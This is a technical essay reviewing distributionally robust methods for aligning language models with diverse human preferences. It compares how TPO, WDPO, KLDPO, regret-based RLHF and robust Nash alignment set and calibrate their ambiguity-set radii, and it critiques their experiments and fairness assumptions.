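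(1 − e) log(1 + exp(−M)) + e log(1 + exp(M)) = log(1 + exp(−M)) + eM

When M is positive, the worst case sets e to its limit ρ. When M is negative, the model already disagrees with the label, and a reversal would lower the loss, so the worst case leaves the label alone. For positive M, the slope of the worst-case loss is ρ − 1/(1 + exp(M)). Setting this to zero gives the margin at which training stops pushing:

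M = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]

| Label radius | Target margin | Target probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | log 99, about 4.6 | 99% |
| 0.05 | log 19, about 2.9 | 95% |
| 0.2 | log 4, about 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% |

A label radius of 0.05 therefore amounts to assuming that up to one person in twenty would have chosen the other response. A developer could compare this with how often people actually disagree. But the assumption is the same for every comparison in a group, as with the smoothed labels that Kim and colleagues suggest for DPO-PRO. The allowance is also added to any dissent already in the data, so if 90% of people prefer A and the radius is 0.05, the target is 85.5%.

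The prompt radius is much harder to interpret. TPO represents each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to process text, and shifts these numbers in the direction that raises the loss most. The transport cost is half the squared length of the shift, and it is infinite if the response changes. Jian and Yang acknowledge that such shifts may not capture all the ways real prompts vary. A radius of 0.01 in these units does not correspond to any stated difference in how people ask questions.

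### Six clusters of text

Jian and Yang's main test uses the Emotion dataset, a set of short English social media posts. They gave a language model the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of each post and sampled eight continuations. A reward model scored these for fear and anger, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

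The researchers formed the groups with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. They used it to sort the embeddings of the prompts and responses into six clusters, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. For the group shift, the test data contained equal amounts of each cluster. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, and for the preference shift, they swapped the weights on fear and anger.

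A single scoring rule, not people, produced the preferences in all six of this benchmark's clusters. The clusters are kinds of text rather than communities, and they differ in subject but share one standard for what is better. The group shift is therefore a useful test of whether a model handles a different mix of subjects, but none of the groups represents a minority opinion. In a separate experiment on general benchmarks, Jian and Yang used the categories of the UltraFeedback dataset as groups.

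The next table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, averaged over three runs. Each version in the middle rows uses one component of TPO.

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Group radius only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Prompt radius only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% |
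| Label radius only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| All three | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

The prompt radius did best among the single components in every column, including the one with no shift. It beat the group radius under the group shift and the label radius under the preference shift, where those radii would be expected to help most. Its lead over ordinary DPO was larger without a shift (6.0 points) than under the group shift (4.3 points). The most likely explanation is that small disturbances to the prompts act as a regularizer and make the model better on rare kinds of text in general, as strong regularization did for Sagawa and Hashimoto.

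Worst-group accuracy is also a poor measure of protection against changing shares, because accuracy within each cluster should stay the same, apart from sampling error, when only the clusters' sizes change. Average accuracy is more informative because it depends on the shares. Moving from the training mix to equal shares reduced it by 5.1 points for ordinary DPO, 3.1 for the prompt-only version and 1.9 for the group-only version. The group radius made the model less sensitive to the mix, as intended. But the group-only version started from a lower accuracy and finished at 83.0%, barely ahead of the other two single-component versions at 82.8%.

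The pattern did not hold for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. Under the group shift, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% for both ordinary DPO and the group-only version, and 83.5% for the full method with all three components. The prompt-only and label-only versions were slightly below DPO. Results varied by one to two points between runs, so these differences mean little. There is better evidence that the full method helps than there is for any explanation of how its parts contribute. Across two Qwen and two LLaMA models, the full method raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four shifted tests, by 0.5 to 4.7 points.

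The way Jian and Yang tuned the radii may explain why the group radius did so little. They tried group radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance from the training shares to equal shares is

(0.40 − 0.167) + (0.25 − 0.167) = 0.317

so the population in the group test lay outside every ambiguity set they tried. They also chose among the radii by average accuracy on validation data that had the same skewed shares as the training data and no shift of any kind. This rewards whichever radius suits the existing population, and gives no reason to pay for protection against a different one. Average accuracy counts the largest cluster more than thirteen times as heavily as the smallest.

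Jian and Yang describe GRPO as a special case of their group-only version, which is true only if the radius is large enough. GRPO can put all the weight on the smallest cluster, which here would require a radius of 0.97. The results therefore do not show how GRPO would have performed.

A developer who expected a particular shift could choose more directly. If she expected equal shares, she could set the group radius to at least 0.317 or weight the clusters equally. She could also tune on data with the expected shares. Any of these would require her to say what shift she expects, which Jian and Yang did not have to do because they tuned on unshifted data.

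### When one group dominates

A maximin rule, which depends only on the worst-off group's loss, can let a few people determine the model for everybody. Suppose one group, with 99% of users, has a loss of 0.30 under one model and 0.90 under another, while the other 1% have losses of 1.00 and 0.95. GRPO would choose the second model, giving the small group a tiny gain even though the probability of the majority's choices would typically fall from 74% to 41%. The rule would likewise accept almost any leak from the bucket in Okun's experiment.

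Poor measurement makes this worse. If 30% of one group's labels are random reversals of what its members prefer, the lowest average loss any model can reach on that group is 0.61, compared with 0.20 for a group with 5% reversals. The first group could keep most of the weight throughout training because of its noisy labels, even though no model could serve it better. A small group's loss is also estimated from few comparisons, so the estimate can be high by chance.

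*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that applies to MaxMin-RLHF in particular. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group is worst off. Suppose one group gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 0, and a second group gives them 0 and 1. If we add 3 to the second group's rewards, maximin selects A. If we subtract 3 instead, it selects B.

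They prove that, under mild conditions, if a response's overall score depends only on the rewards for that response, the only rules without this defect are weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant). They recommend the average over users, arguing that other weights would treat people unequally. This average cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, so their proposal also requires some information about who gave which label. The objection does not apply to GRPO, which compares losses, in which the constants cancel, but GRPO is still vulnerable to noisy labels.

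One of Shirali and colleagues' examples shows that the choice between averaging and maximin is also a moral one. A third of users strongly prefer long summaries, with rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short. Another third have the reverse preference, and the rest slightly prefer medium, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium, so averaging favours the extremes. If we take the rewards as comparable, maximin favours medium, the only length with a reward above 0 for every group. Shirali and colleagues call a preference for medium "mediocrity promotion" and count it against ordinary DPO, but someone else might call it a fair compromise.

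Averaging can also let one group dominate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The penalized objective raises the odds of each choice to the power 1/β. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the starting model is indifferent and β is 0.1, the trained model will choose A with odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 98% of the time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats this as a fault in the objective itself, which later corrections to a deployed model cannot remove. Since ordinary training already lets the largest group prevail, a developer has to decide how far each group may prevail over the others.

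Limiting the weights is the simplest reply to the objection. In the example with the 1% group, the second model wins only if that group can have more than 92% of the weight, so a group radius of 0.2, which caps it at 21%, is enough to prevent the bad outcome. Ramesh and colleagues propose a similar limit in an appendix, where they mix the worst-group loss with an ordinary weighted average. Each group's weight then lies between

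(1 − χ) μ_g and (1 − χ) μ_g + χ

where μ_g is its weight in the average and χ controls the mixture. With χ at 0.2, and μ_g equal to the group's share of the data, the 1% group can have between 0.8% and 20.8% of the weight. If the developer instead gives the two groups equal weights in the average, the range is 40% to 60%. The choice of μ decides whether people or groups count equally before any robustness comes in. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

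Limits on weight do not help when the records of group membership are wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues address this problem in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020), for classifiers that must meet a fairness standard for each group. Suppose a developer uses postcodes to infer social class, and a fraction γ of a group's true members are recorded in the wrong class. If the group's recorded size is right, the total variation distance between its true data and its recorded data is at most γ. The developer can therefore put a set of radius γ around each recorded group and require the classifier to meet the standard for every distribution in it, which guarantees that the classifier meets the standard for the true group too. The radius is an error rate that the developer can measure, for example with census data or a small sample in which the true groups are known.

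This protection can be too cautious because it assumes that the errors fall in the most damaging way. Wang and colleagues offer a second method that uses more detail about which groups get mistaken for which. It gives each record a probability of belonging to each group and takes the worst case only over probabilities that fit the known pattern of errors.

Using such sets in a maximin rule would make dominance more likely, because a badly recorded group would have a larger set and so a higher worst-case loss. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using constraints. A group affects training only until it meets the standard, and then the developer can minimize the average loss. This works if every group can reach the standard, and somebody has to decide how high to set it.

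A developer could also compare each group's result with the best result achievable for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues define an alignment gap, the difference between a group's result under the shared model and under the best model for that group alone, but use it only in their impossibility result. If training minimized the largest gap instead of raising the lowest reward, the arbitrary constants would cancel, and in the example with responses A and B the rule would choose A whatever number we added. Applied to losses, the same subtraction would remove the 0.61 that no model can eliminate. This approach requires a separate model for every group, and those models are least reliable for the smallest groups. The gap also depends on which responses are available, so adding a response that one group loves but the shared model will never give could change how the rule ranks the other responses.

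## Similarity between people in Wasserstein methods

Group methods can only reweight people who are already in the data. A Wasserstein set also includes populations with new data points, formed by altering existing ones. By setting the transport cost, a developer therefore decides which people missing from the data are similar enough to those in it to prepare for.

### Which absent people count as near

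Suppose everyone in the training data is at the same distance c from an absent group. Moving a share s of the population into that group gives a first-order Wasserstein distance of s × c, so at radius ρ the group's share can be at most ρ/c. The second-order distance, which the main method for language models uses, is the square root of the average squared distance moved, so the largest share is (ρ/c)².

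| Distance to the absent group | Largest share at radius 0.1, first order | Largest share at radius 0.1, second order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% |

Both versions would also allow everyone in the data to move by 0.1. The second-order version therefore allows small changes in everyone much more readily than the addition of a few very different people.

When several groups are absent from the data, the transport cost helps determine which of them training prepares for. Suppose people in the data have a loss of 0.3, an absent group at distance 0.2 has a loss of 1.0, and another at distance 2 has a loss of 3.0. With a first-order radius of 0.1, half of the probability can move to the nearer group, which raises the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Only 5% can move to the farther group, which raises the loss by 0.05 × 2.7 = 0.135. The worst case therefore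 moves probability to the nearer group, even though the model serves the farther one much worse.

People can reasonably disagree about these distances. Suppose all the annotators prefer answers that recommend a paid carer at home for an ageing parent. One absent group would prefer that the parent move in with relatives, and another would prefer a nursing home. Someone who thinks it matters most whether relatives provide the care would place the annotators closer to the nursing home group. Someone who thinks it matters most whether the parent lives in a household or an institution would place them closer to the group that favours relatives. If the closer group is at a distance of 0.2 and the farther one at 2, the first view lets the nursing home group make up at most 50% of the population and the other group at most 5%, while the second view reverses these limits.

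Zhu and colleagues suggest a distance based on how the arm moves for a robot arm, and one based on the length of the shortest route for navigation. There is no equally obvious way to measure how far apart two people's preferences are. Jian and Yang set all distances between groups to 1, which is also a substantive choice because it puts villagers as far from people in the next town as from people in another country.

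### Wasserstein DPO and its gradient penalty

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), Xu and colleagues' counterpart to KLDPO, minimizes the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein set. The theory does not specify how to measure the distance between two comparisons. WDPO's statistical guarantee has the same n^(−1/4) rate as KLDPO's, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. The guarantee holds for any distance, as long as every population in the set contains sufficiently varied pairs of responses, so it gives a developer little help in choosing a distance.

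Searching the set directly is impractical, because the developer has no samples from the other populations. Xu and colleagues instead use a 2022 theorem by Gao and colleagues that replaces the search with a penalty. The reasoning is easiest to follow for small changes. If comparison i shifts by a small amount δᵢ, its loss changes by about ∇ℓᵢ · δᵢ, where the gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how fast the loss changes as the data point (not the model) changes. A second-order radius limits the average squared length of the shifts to ρ². The loss rises most when each comparison moves along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. The worst-case loss is then approximately

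average of ℓᵢ + ρ × √(average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²)

If two comparisons have gradients of lengths 1 and 3 and the radius is 0.1, the worst case shifts the first comparison by 0.045 and the second by 0.134, and the penalty is 0.22.

This formula depends only on the training points and the slope of the loss at each of them, so the group at distance 2 in the earlier example would have no effect on training, however high its loss. The theorem also assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. That assumption suits sampling error but not preference shift, and the theorem does not show that the penalty approximates the worst case for a shift of fixed size.

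Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on a batch.
2. Compute the gradient penalty.
3. Add the two.
4. Update the model to reduce the sum.

In practice, averages over the few examples on each processor were too noisy, as they were for KLDPO's weights, so Xu and colleagues dropped the square root from the penalty and used ℓᵢ + ρₒ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² for each comparison. They justify this as an upper bound, because √x is less than x when x is greater than 1. But the inequality reverses when the average squared gradient is below 1. If it is 0.04, for example, the original penalty would be 0.2ρₒ and the replacement is 0.04ρₒ.

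The change also gives ρₒ a different meaning. The new penalty is the result of charging for distance instead of limiting it:

max over δ of { ∇ℓ · δ − ‖δ‖²/(4ρₒ) } = ρₒ‖∇ℓ‖²

The most damaging shift has length 2ρₒ‖∇ℓ‖. With ρₒ at 0.005, one of the values in the experiments, a comparison with a gradient of length 10 moves by 0.1, and one with a gradient of length 1 moves by 0.01. Like the temperature in KLDPO, ρₒ sets the strength of a penalty, and the effective radius shrinks as the model becomes less sensitive to its inputs. Someone who read ρₒ as a radius would misjudge which populations the training covered.

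### Distances between word embeddings

Computing the penalty requires differentiating the loss with respect to the data. A language model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers, one for each token, and one cannot differentiate with respect to those. Xu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they instead use the output of the embedding layer, the model's first layer, which replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in earlier training. Two texts are therefore similar if these lists are close together. The notion of similarity in WDPO comes from the developer's starting model, without input from annotators or users. That model was OpenAI's GPT-2 in one experiment and Meta's Llama in the others.

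The label is not part of the embedded text, so a small shift can change the wording of a comparison but not which response the person chose. The formal definition includes the label in each data point, so the set could contain users who read the same prompt and two responses but prefer the other response. The penalty leaves those users out, even though Xu and colleagues introduce the problem with this case, in which the training population favours one completion and the users favour the other. TPO covers it with a separate cost for reversing labels.

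Even for changes in wording, these distances can place a prompt closer to its opposite than to its translation. The embedding layer looks up each token without regard to the rest of the sentence. Suppose that any two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart. Translating a 25-token prompt into 25 different tokens then moves it by √25, or 5, while replacing "safe" with "unsafe" moves it by 1. At a second-order radius of 0.1, up to 1% of prompts could turn into their opposites but only 0.04% into their translations. Real embeddings place many related words closer together, which would reduce the contrast. How well they do so for a given language likely depends on how much of that language the model was trained on.

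Dong lists as a limitation of robust DPO that the transport cost "may not reflect human similarity". Xu and colleagues chose the embedding layer because gradients are available there, and they do not compare its distances with people's judgments. To make this comparison, a developer could show people from several language communities three prompts, ask which of the first two is more like the third, and count how often the embeddings give the same answer. She would have to calculate agreement separately for each community, because a high overall figure can hide poor agreement in some of them. For example, if three quarters of the participants came from one community, overall agreement would be 80% even if it was 90% in that community and 50% among the rest, which is no better than guessing.

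If the communities disagreed about similarity, no single distance measure could match both. Averaging their judgments would let the larger community decide what counts as similar before preferences were considered. The developer could instead use the smaller of the two distances for each pair of prompts. This would protect people whom either community considers near, but it would enlarge the ambiguity set and probably reduce average performance. None of these remedies helps users who type identical prompts but want different answers, because the distance between their prompts is zero.

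### Tests on emotions, reward scores and benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested WDPO and KLDPO in three settings. Reward models supplied all the preferences, so none of the tests compared real groups of people.

In the first setting, the team used the Emotion dataset, as Jian and Yang did. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to score posts for five emotions and another to continue them. They then used the scores to label pairs of continuations, with most of the weight on fear and a little on anger. They trained models on these pairs and evaluated them with weights that moved gradually towards anger. DPO did best when the weights were close to those used in training, and much worse as anger gained weight. WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable across the range and beat DPO once the weights had shifted. The pattern was the same whether the team added the two weighted scores or multiplied them.

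This test comes closest to a preference shift, since the evaluation rewards something different from the training labels, but a single classifier produced both the labels and the evaluation scores. The stability may also have a simpler explanation, because a model that had learned the preference for fear less thoroughly would lose less when anger gained weight, with or without an ambiguity set. A comparison with ordinary DPO under a stronger penalty for drift would have helped to rule this out.

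The second setting used ArmoRM, a reward model that gives a response 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. For each of three pairs of scores, the team trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on preferences that weighted the two scores equally. They then evaluated it on four individual scores (helpfulness, correctness, coherence and honesty) and on ArmoRM's overall score. Training on truthfulness and complexity used none of these five evaluation scores, while training on correctness and helpfulness used two of them.

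Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores for every training pair. This is a good result but an odd one, because robust methods are supposed to give up some performance on the training preferences to protect against others. DPO should therefore have an advantage on the scores it was trained on. Its lower results there suggest that the robust methods mainly reduced overfitting, which improves a model for everyone. The same explanation seemed likely for TPO's prompt radius.

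In additional runs, the team again trained on equal weights but varied the evaluation weights from one extreme to the other. Both robust methods clearly beat DPO at both extremes when the two scores were honesty and complexity. WDPO held up particularly well when the scores were helpfulness and coherence.

For the third setting, the team generated ten responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, and paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the three with the largest differences: IFEval (instruction following), MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (multistep reasoning).

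| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B, WDPO (ρₒ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On the other three benchmarks, no robust version of these two models differed from DPO by more than 0.04. There are no WDPO results for the 8B model because WDPO computes two gradients per step, which required too much computation.

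KLDPO's gains in instruction following are large and appear at every size, including the 1B model, where the best setting raised the score from 0.48 to 0.56. The gains in mathematics are harder to interpret. The 8B model scored 0.03 after DPO, below the 1B model's 0.08 after two epochs of DPO. A larger model from the same family should do better, so DPO probably damaged the 8B model's mathematical ability or the way it presented its answers. The comparison does not include the Llama models before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved mathematical performance or merely damaged it less than DPO did.

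The loss on MuSR is also substantial. At a temperature of 0.005, the 8B model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.26 on questions about where objects are and from 0.35 to 0.24 on assigning people to teams, but only from 0.56 to 0.54 on murder mysteries. Xu and colleagues emphasize the improvement on most tasks and describe the losses on the 1B model as slight. A developer who needed this kind of reasoning from the 8B model would have reason to prefer DPO.

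These benchmarks have correct answers that people with very different values would usually accept. They can show whether robust training makes a model more or less capable, but a higher IFEval score does not show that the model would suit people whose preferences were missing from the data.

### Regret in place of reward

One can also define similarity by how people rate responses instead of by what they write. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes that each user would give every possible response a score. The reference distribution is the learned reward model, treated as a single typical user. For each prompt, the ambiguity set contains every population of users whose scores are within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned ones. Two users are close if they would rate the same responses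 similarly, which is nearer to what most people would mean by similar preferences.

The developer still has to decide how to combine differences in scores. Suppose one user differs from the reward model by 1 point on a single response, and another differs by 0.1 on each of ten responses. Wang and colleagues use the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which puts both users at a distance of 1 from the model. The second user would be at 0.32 under Euclidean distance and at 0.1 under the largest single difference (ℓ∞).

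Their main reason for choosing ℓ1 is practical. Training samples only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can produce. They prove that among the distances in this family, only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ let the algorithm calculate the correction for a response from that response's own probability. The two lead to the same trained model if the ℓ∞ radius is half as large. This is a good reason to use ℓ1 in an algorithm, but not evidence about how users' opinions differ.

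The set also does not account for how divided users are. Wang and colleagues show that, because training is meant to achieve a high expected reward, a population affects the result only through its average scores. If half the users would give a response +1 and half would give it −1, the result is the same as if everyone gave it 0. The method therefore protects against changes in average opinion, but not against users becoming more divided while the average stays the same.

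The usual robust objective would maximize the expected reward on the worst population in the set. Wang and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret instead, meaning the difference between the expected reward and the best that any policy could have achieved for the same population. Write πᵢ for the probability of response i and sᵢ for its average score. The worst-case regret is

max over s within δ of the learned scores of { highest sᵢ − Σ πᵢ sᵢ }

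The two objectives can lead to different policies even with two responses. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and δ is 1.5.

| Probability of giving A | Worst-case expected reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 83% | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Worst-case reward favours an even split. If the model always gave A, a population that scored A at −0.5 would receive −0.5, and an even split would halve that loss. Worst-case regret favours giving A five times out of six. With an even split, regret is highest for a population that scores A at 2.5, which would receive 1.25 instead of 2.5.

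Both objectives give A every time while δ is below the gap between the learned scores, which is 1. Above 1, maximizing worst-case reward switches immediately to an even split, so the reward model's preference for A no longer has an effect. Minimizing regret lowers A's share gradually, to 67% when δ is 3 and 55% when δ is 10.

Regret has an advantage when some people are hard to please. If a population scores every response one point lower, its expected reward falls by a point but its regret stays the same, since no policy could have avoided the drop. This removes the arbitrary constants that Shirali and colleagues objected to in maximin rules, as the alignment gap of Chakraborty and colleagues would. But the regret policy can leave users worse off. If they score A at −0.5 and B at 0, the even split gives them −0.25 and the regret policy −0.42. The regret policy does better if they score A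 at 2.5 and B at 0, giving them 2.08 instead of 1.25. A developer choosing between the two objectives has to decide whether it is worse to give people a bad answer or to withhold a very good one.

Wang and colleagues prove that if users rank the responses in the same order as the reward model, the regret policy gives them at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy. This covers users who agree with the reward model about which answers are better but not about how much better. It excludes anyone who prefers B to A when the reward model ranks A higher, and preference shift matters most for those users.

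In training, the method adds a bonus to the reward of responses that score well but that the model rarely produces. The team's best version spreads the bonus over several sampled responses and increases the radius as the model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model tends to be less reliable on unfamiliar responses. Increasing the radius this way suits errors in the reward model, but it would be hard to justify for preference shift, because how much two communities disagree does not depend on how far training has moved a language model.

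The experiments study over-optimization, in which a model's score from the reward model used to train it keeps rising while its real quality falls. The team trained a small Qwen model with one reward model and evaluated it with a larger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest improvement under the evaluator, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
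|---|---|
| Regret, bonus spread over responses and growing radius | 1.43 |
| Group relative policy optimization, no robustness | 1.27 |
| Proximal policy optimization, no robustness | 1.20 |
| Regret, bonus given to one response | 1.17 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Four other methods for limiting over-optimization reached between 0.87 and 1.00. The simpler regret method did much better than worst-case reward, which supports the claim that worst-case reward is too cautious here. But it still did worse than both standard methods, so the full version's advantage over ordinary training depends on the refinements as well as on regret.

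No person judged the responses in this comparison. The two reward models also ranked most pairs the same way, which is close to the case where, by the theorem, regret should do better. A harder test would be to train on one community's ratings and evaluate with those of a community that often ranks the responses the other way, and worst-case reward might do better there.

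## Can data justify the radius?

Developers who use the methods described so far usually try a few radii and keep one that scores well. Data could better justify their choice. The size of a sample limits how far it is likely to be from the distribution it was drawn from, and surveys record how much groups of people differ in what they want from a language model. The two kinds of evidence lead to very different radii.

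### Calibrating to sampling error

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) work out how much a radius reduces statistical efficiency. They start from REBEL, a training method that samples two responses to a prompt and scores both with a reward model. It then adjusts the language model so that the change in the responses' relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards, using squared error as the loss. DRO-REBEL, their robust version, minimizes the worst-case loss over a chi-squared, KL or Wasserstein ambiguity set.

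Their main theorem concerns the parameters fitted to n comparisons. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, it bounds the distance from these to the parameters that would be best under the same objective with unlimited data:

error ≤ C₁ √(1/n) + C₂ √Δ

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n, and Δ bounds the gap between the robust loss and the ordinary average loss. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second is the extra error from using the robust loss. For small chi-squared and KL sets, Δ is proportional to √ρ, so the second term is proportional to the fourth root of the radius.

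The radius of such a set can shrink no faster than about 1/n if the set is to keep containing the population that the data came from. The second term then shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. If the radius shrinks like 1/n², halving the error takes only four times as much data, but the set soon becomes too small to contain that population. Sahu and Wells call this "no free lunch". They also prove a lower bound of the same form, but the proof uses objectives that only have to stay within Δ of the ordinary loss. It therefore does not show that an actual chi-squared set requires this much data, and they offer the n^(−1/4) limit as a hypothesis.

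They illustrate the trade-off with a simulation of 15 groups whose true shares they know. If p_k is the true share of group k and p̂_k its share in the sample, Pearson's classic test statistic is

n Σ (p̂_k − p_k)² / p_k

The sum is the chi-squared divergence between the sample and the truth. With K groups, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so 95% of samples satisfy

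divergence ≤ χ²(K − 1) / n

where χ²(K − 1) is the distribution's 95th percentile. Sahu and Wells use the right-hand side as the radius. For samples of 1,000 to 16,000, radii calibrated in this way contained the true shares about as often as intended, and the error in the parameters fell at roughly the slower rate. They compared this with a radius of 0.7/n². At n = 1,000 that is 0.0000007, while the average divergence from sampling alone is 0.014, so the set would practically never contain the truth.

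Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons from six groups. The 95th percentile for five degrees of freedom is 11.07, which gives a radius of 0.0011. The next table shows how much this radius would protect a group with a 5% share.

| Comparisons | Calibrated radius | Largest share the 5% group can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 5.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.00011 | 5.2% |

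Guaranteeing a bound on that group's own average loss, as Hashimoto's team set out to do, requires the ambiguity set to include a population made up entirely of the group. That takes a radius of 1/0.05 − 1, or 19, which is about 17,000 times the calibrated value for 10,000 comparisons. Even with a single comparison, the calibration would give a radius below 19.

The formula also assumes that each comparison is an independent draw, but annotators usually label many pairs each. If 250 people each labeled 40 pairs, the group shares depend on 250 independent draws rather than 10,000. The radius then rises to 0.044, and the 5% group can reach 9.6%. If recruiters filled quotas, they set the shares themselves, so the shares have no sampling error that could be used to calibrate the radius.

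Wasserstein sets are harder to calibrate. The radius that covers sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of dimensions in which the data effectively vary. If d is 100, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million reduces the radius by less than 5%. Sahu and Wells call a radius proportional to 1/n unrealistic for language models and suggest smoothed Wasserstein distances, for which 1/√n is enough in any dimension. In their conclusion, however, they endorse 1/n, which with 10,000 comparisons and the same constant gives a radius one hundredth as large as 1/√n does.

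There is a further obstacle to using a calibrated radius in their chi-squared algorithm for language models. The published formula for the worst-case loss is

min over η of { η + √(2ρ) (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½ }

Under their definition of chi-squared, the factor should be √(1 + ρ), not √(2ρ). With √(2ρ), the expression has no minimum when ρ is below 0.5, because it keeps falling as η decreases. Their program searches a finite list of values for η, so it would always choose the lowest one. The relative weights on the comparisons would then be the same at every radius below 0.5, including 0.0011. This error does not affect the simulation, which used a different solver.

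Sahu and Wells ran the calibration study only in simulation because nobody knows the true shares behind a real preference dataset, so nobody can check whether a set contains them. They give no calibrated radius for their language-model experiments. On held-out pairs from HH, the chi-squared version moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model towards the preferred response 77.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% for REBEL without robustness. This gain is useful, but it is little evidence of whether a calibrated radius would have produced it.

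Other statistical methods could give a less arbitrary or less cautious radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that radii from general probability bounds can be too conservative, and lists alternatives based on resampling or validation data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the loss on validation outcomes stays within the worst-case bound, and doubles the largest candidate radius until that frequency meets a target. This criterion suits the purpose better than the average validation accuracy that Jian and Yang used for TPO. But the bound holds only for the population that supplied the validation outcomes. If the same annotators provide the training and validation data, the method calibrates protection only for people like them.

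### One radius with two meanings

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, by Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), a single radius can represent either sampling error or disagreement between people. Instead of hidden scores, the method uses the probability that people prefer one response to another, for every pair of responses to a prompt. This allows for circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training looks for a model that wins as often as possible against the strongest competitor, under the least favourable probabilities in the ambiguity set. The set limits the sum of the KL divergences over all pairs to the radius, ρ.

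They write that the radius "is generally chosen by domain experts or users". They add that it can come from probability bounds on the error in the estimated preferences, or that the set can represent variation between users or groups of annotators. Both cases use the same formula, but the right value of ρ differs.

If three equally large groups compare the same two responses, and 90%, 60% and 30% of them prefer the first, the average preference for it is 60%. With 1,000 independent labels, the 95% radius for sampling error is 3.84/2,000, or about 0.0019, which covers true averages from 57% to 63%. To include the third group's preferences, the radius has to be 0.18, almost a hundred times as large. Collecting 100,000 labels would reduce the first radius to 0.00002 but leave the second unchanged.

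The two readings are easy to confuse in DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method that varies only the label. In the maternal health experiment, they estimated each preference from ten comparisons by a language model and used a radius of 0.1. The sampling variance of a share q estimated from ten labels is q(1 − q)/10, so a radius of 0.1 allows for exactly one standard error, a range that would contain the true value about 68% of the time. This is a reasonable allowance for the language model's inconsistency, but it is unrelated to how much the mothers in the programme would disagree.

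Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when the radius is wrong. They constructed 60 problems with three responses each, in which one pair of responses had a slim majority (between 51.5% and 54%) and the other two pairs had majorities of at least 75%. When the evaluation radius matched the training radius, the robust policy had a better worst case than the non-robust baseline on all 60 problems. But a policy trained at a radius of 0.4 did worse than the baseline on every problem when the evaluation radius was 0.05. A radius of 0.1, the smallest they trained with in this experiment, would match the 95% sampling error of about 39 labels per pair, so anyone with more labels would need a different justification for it.

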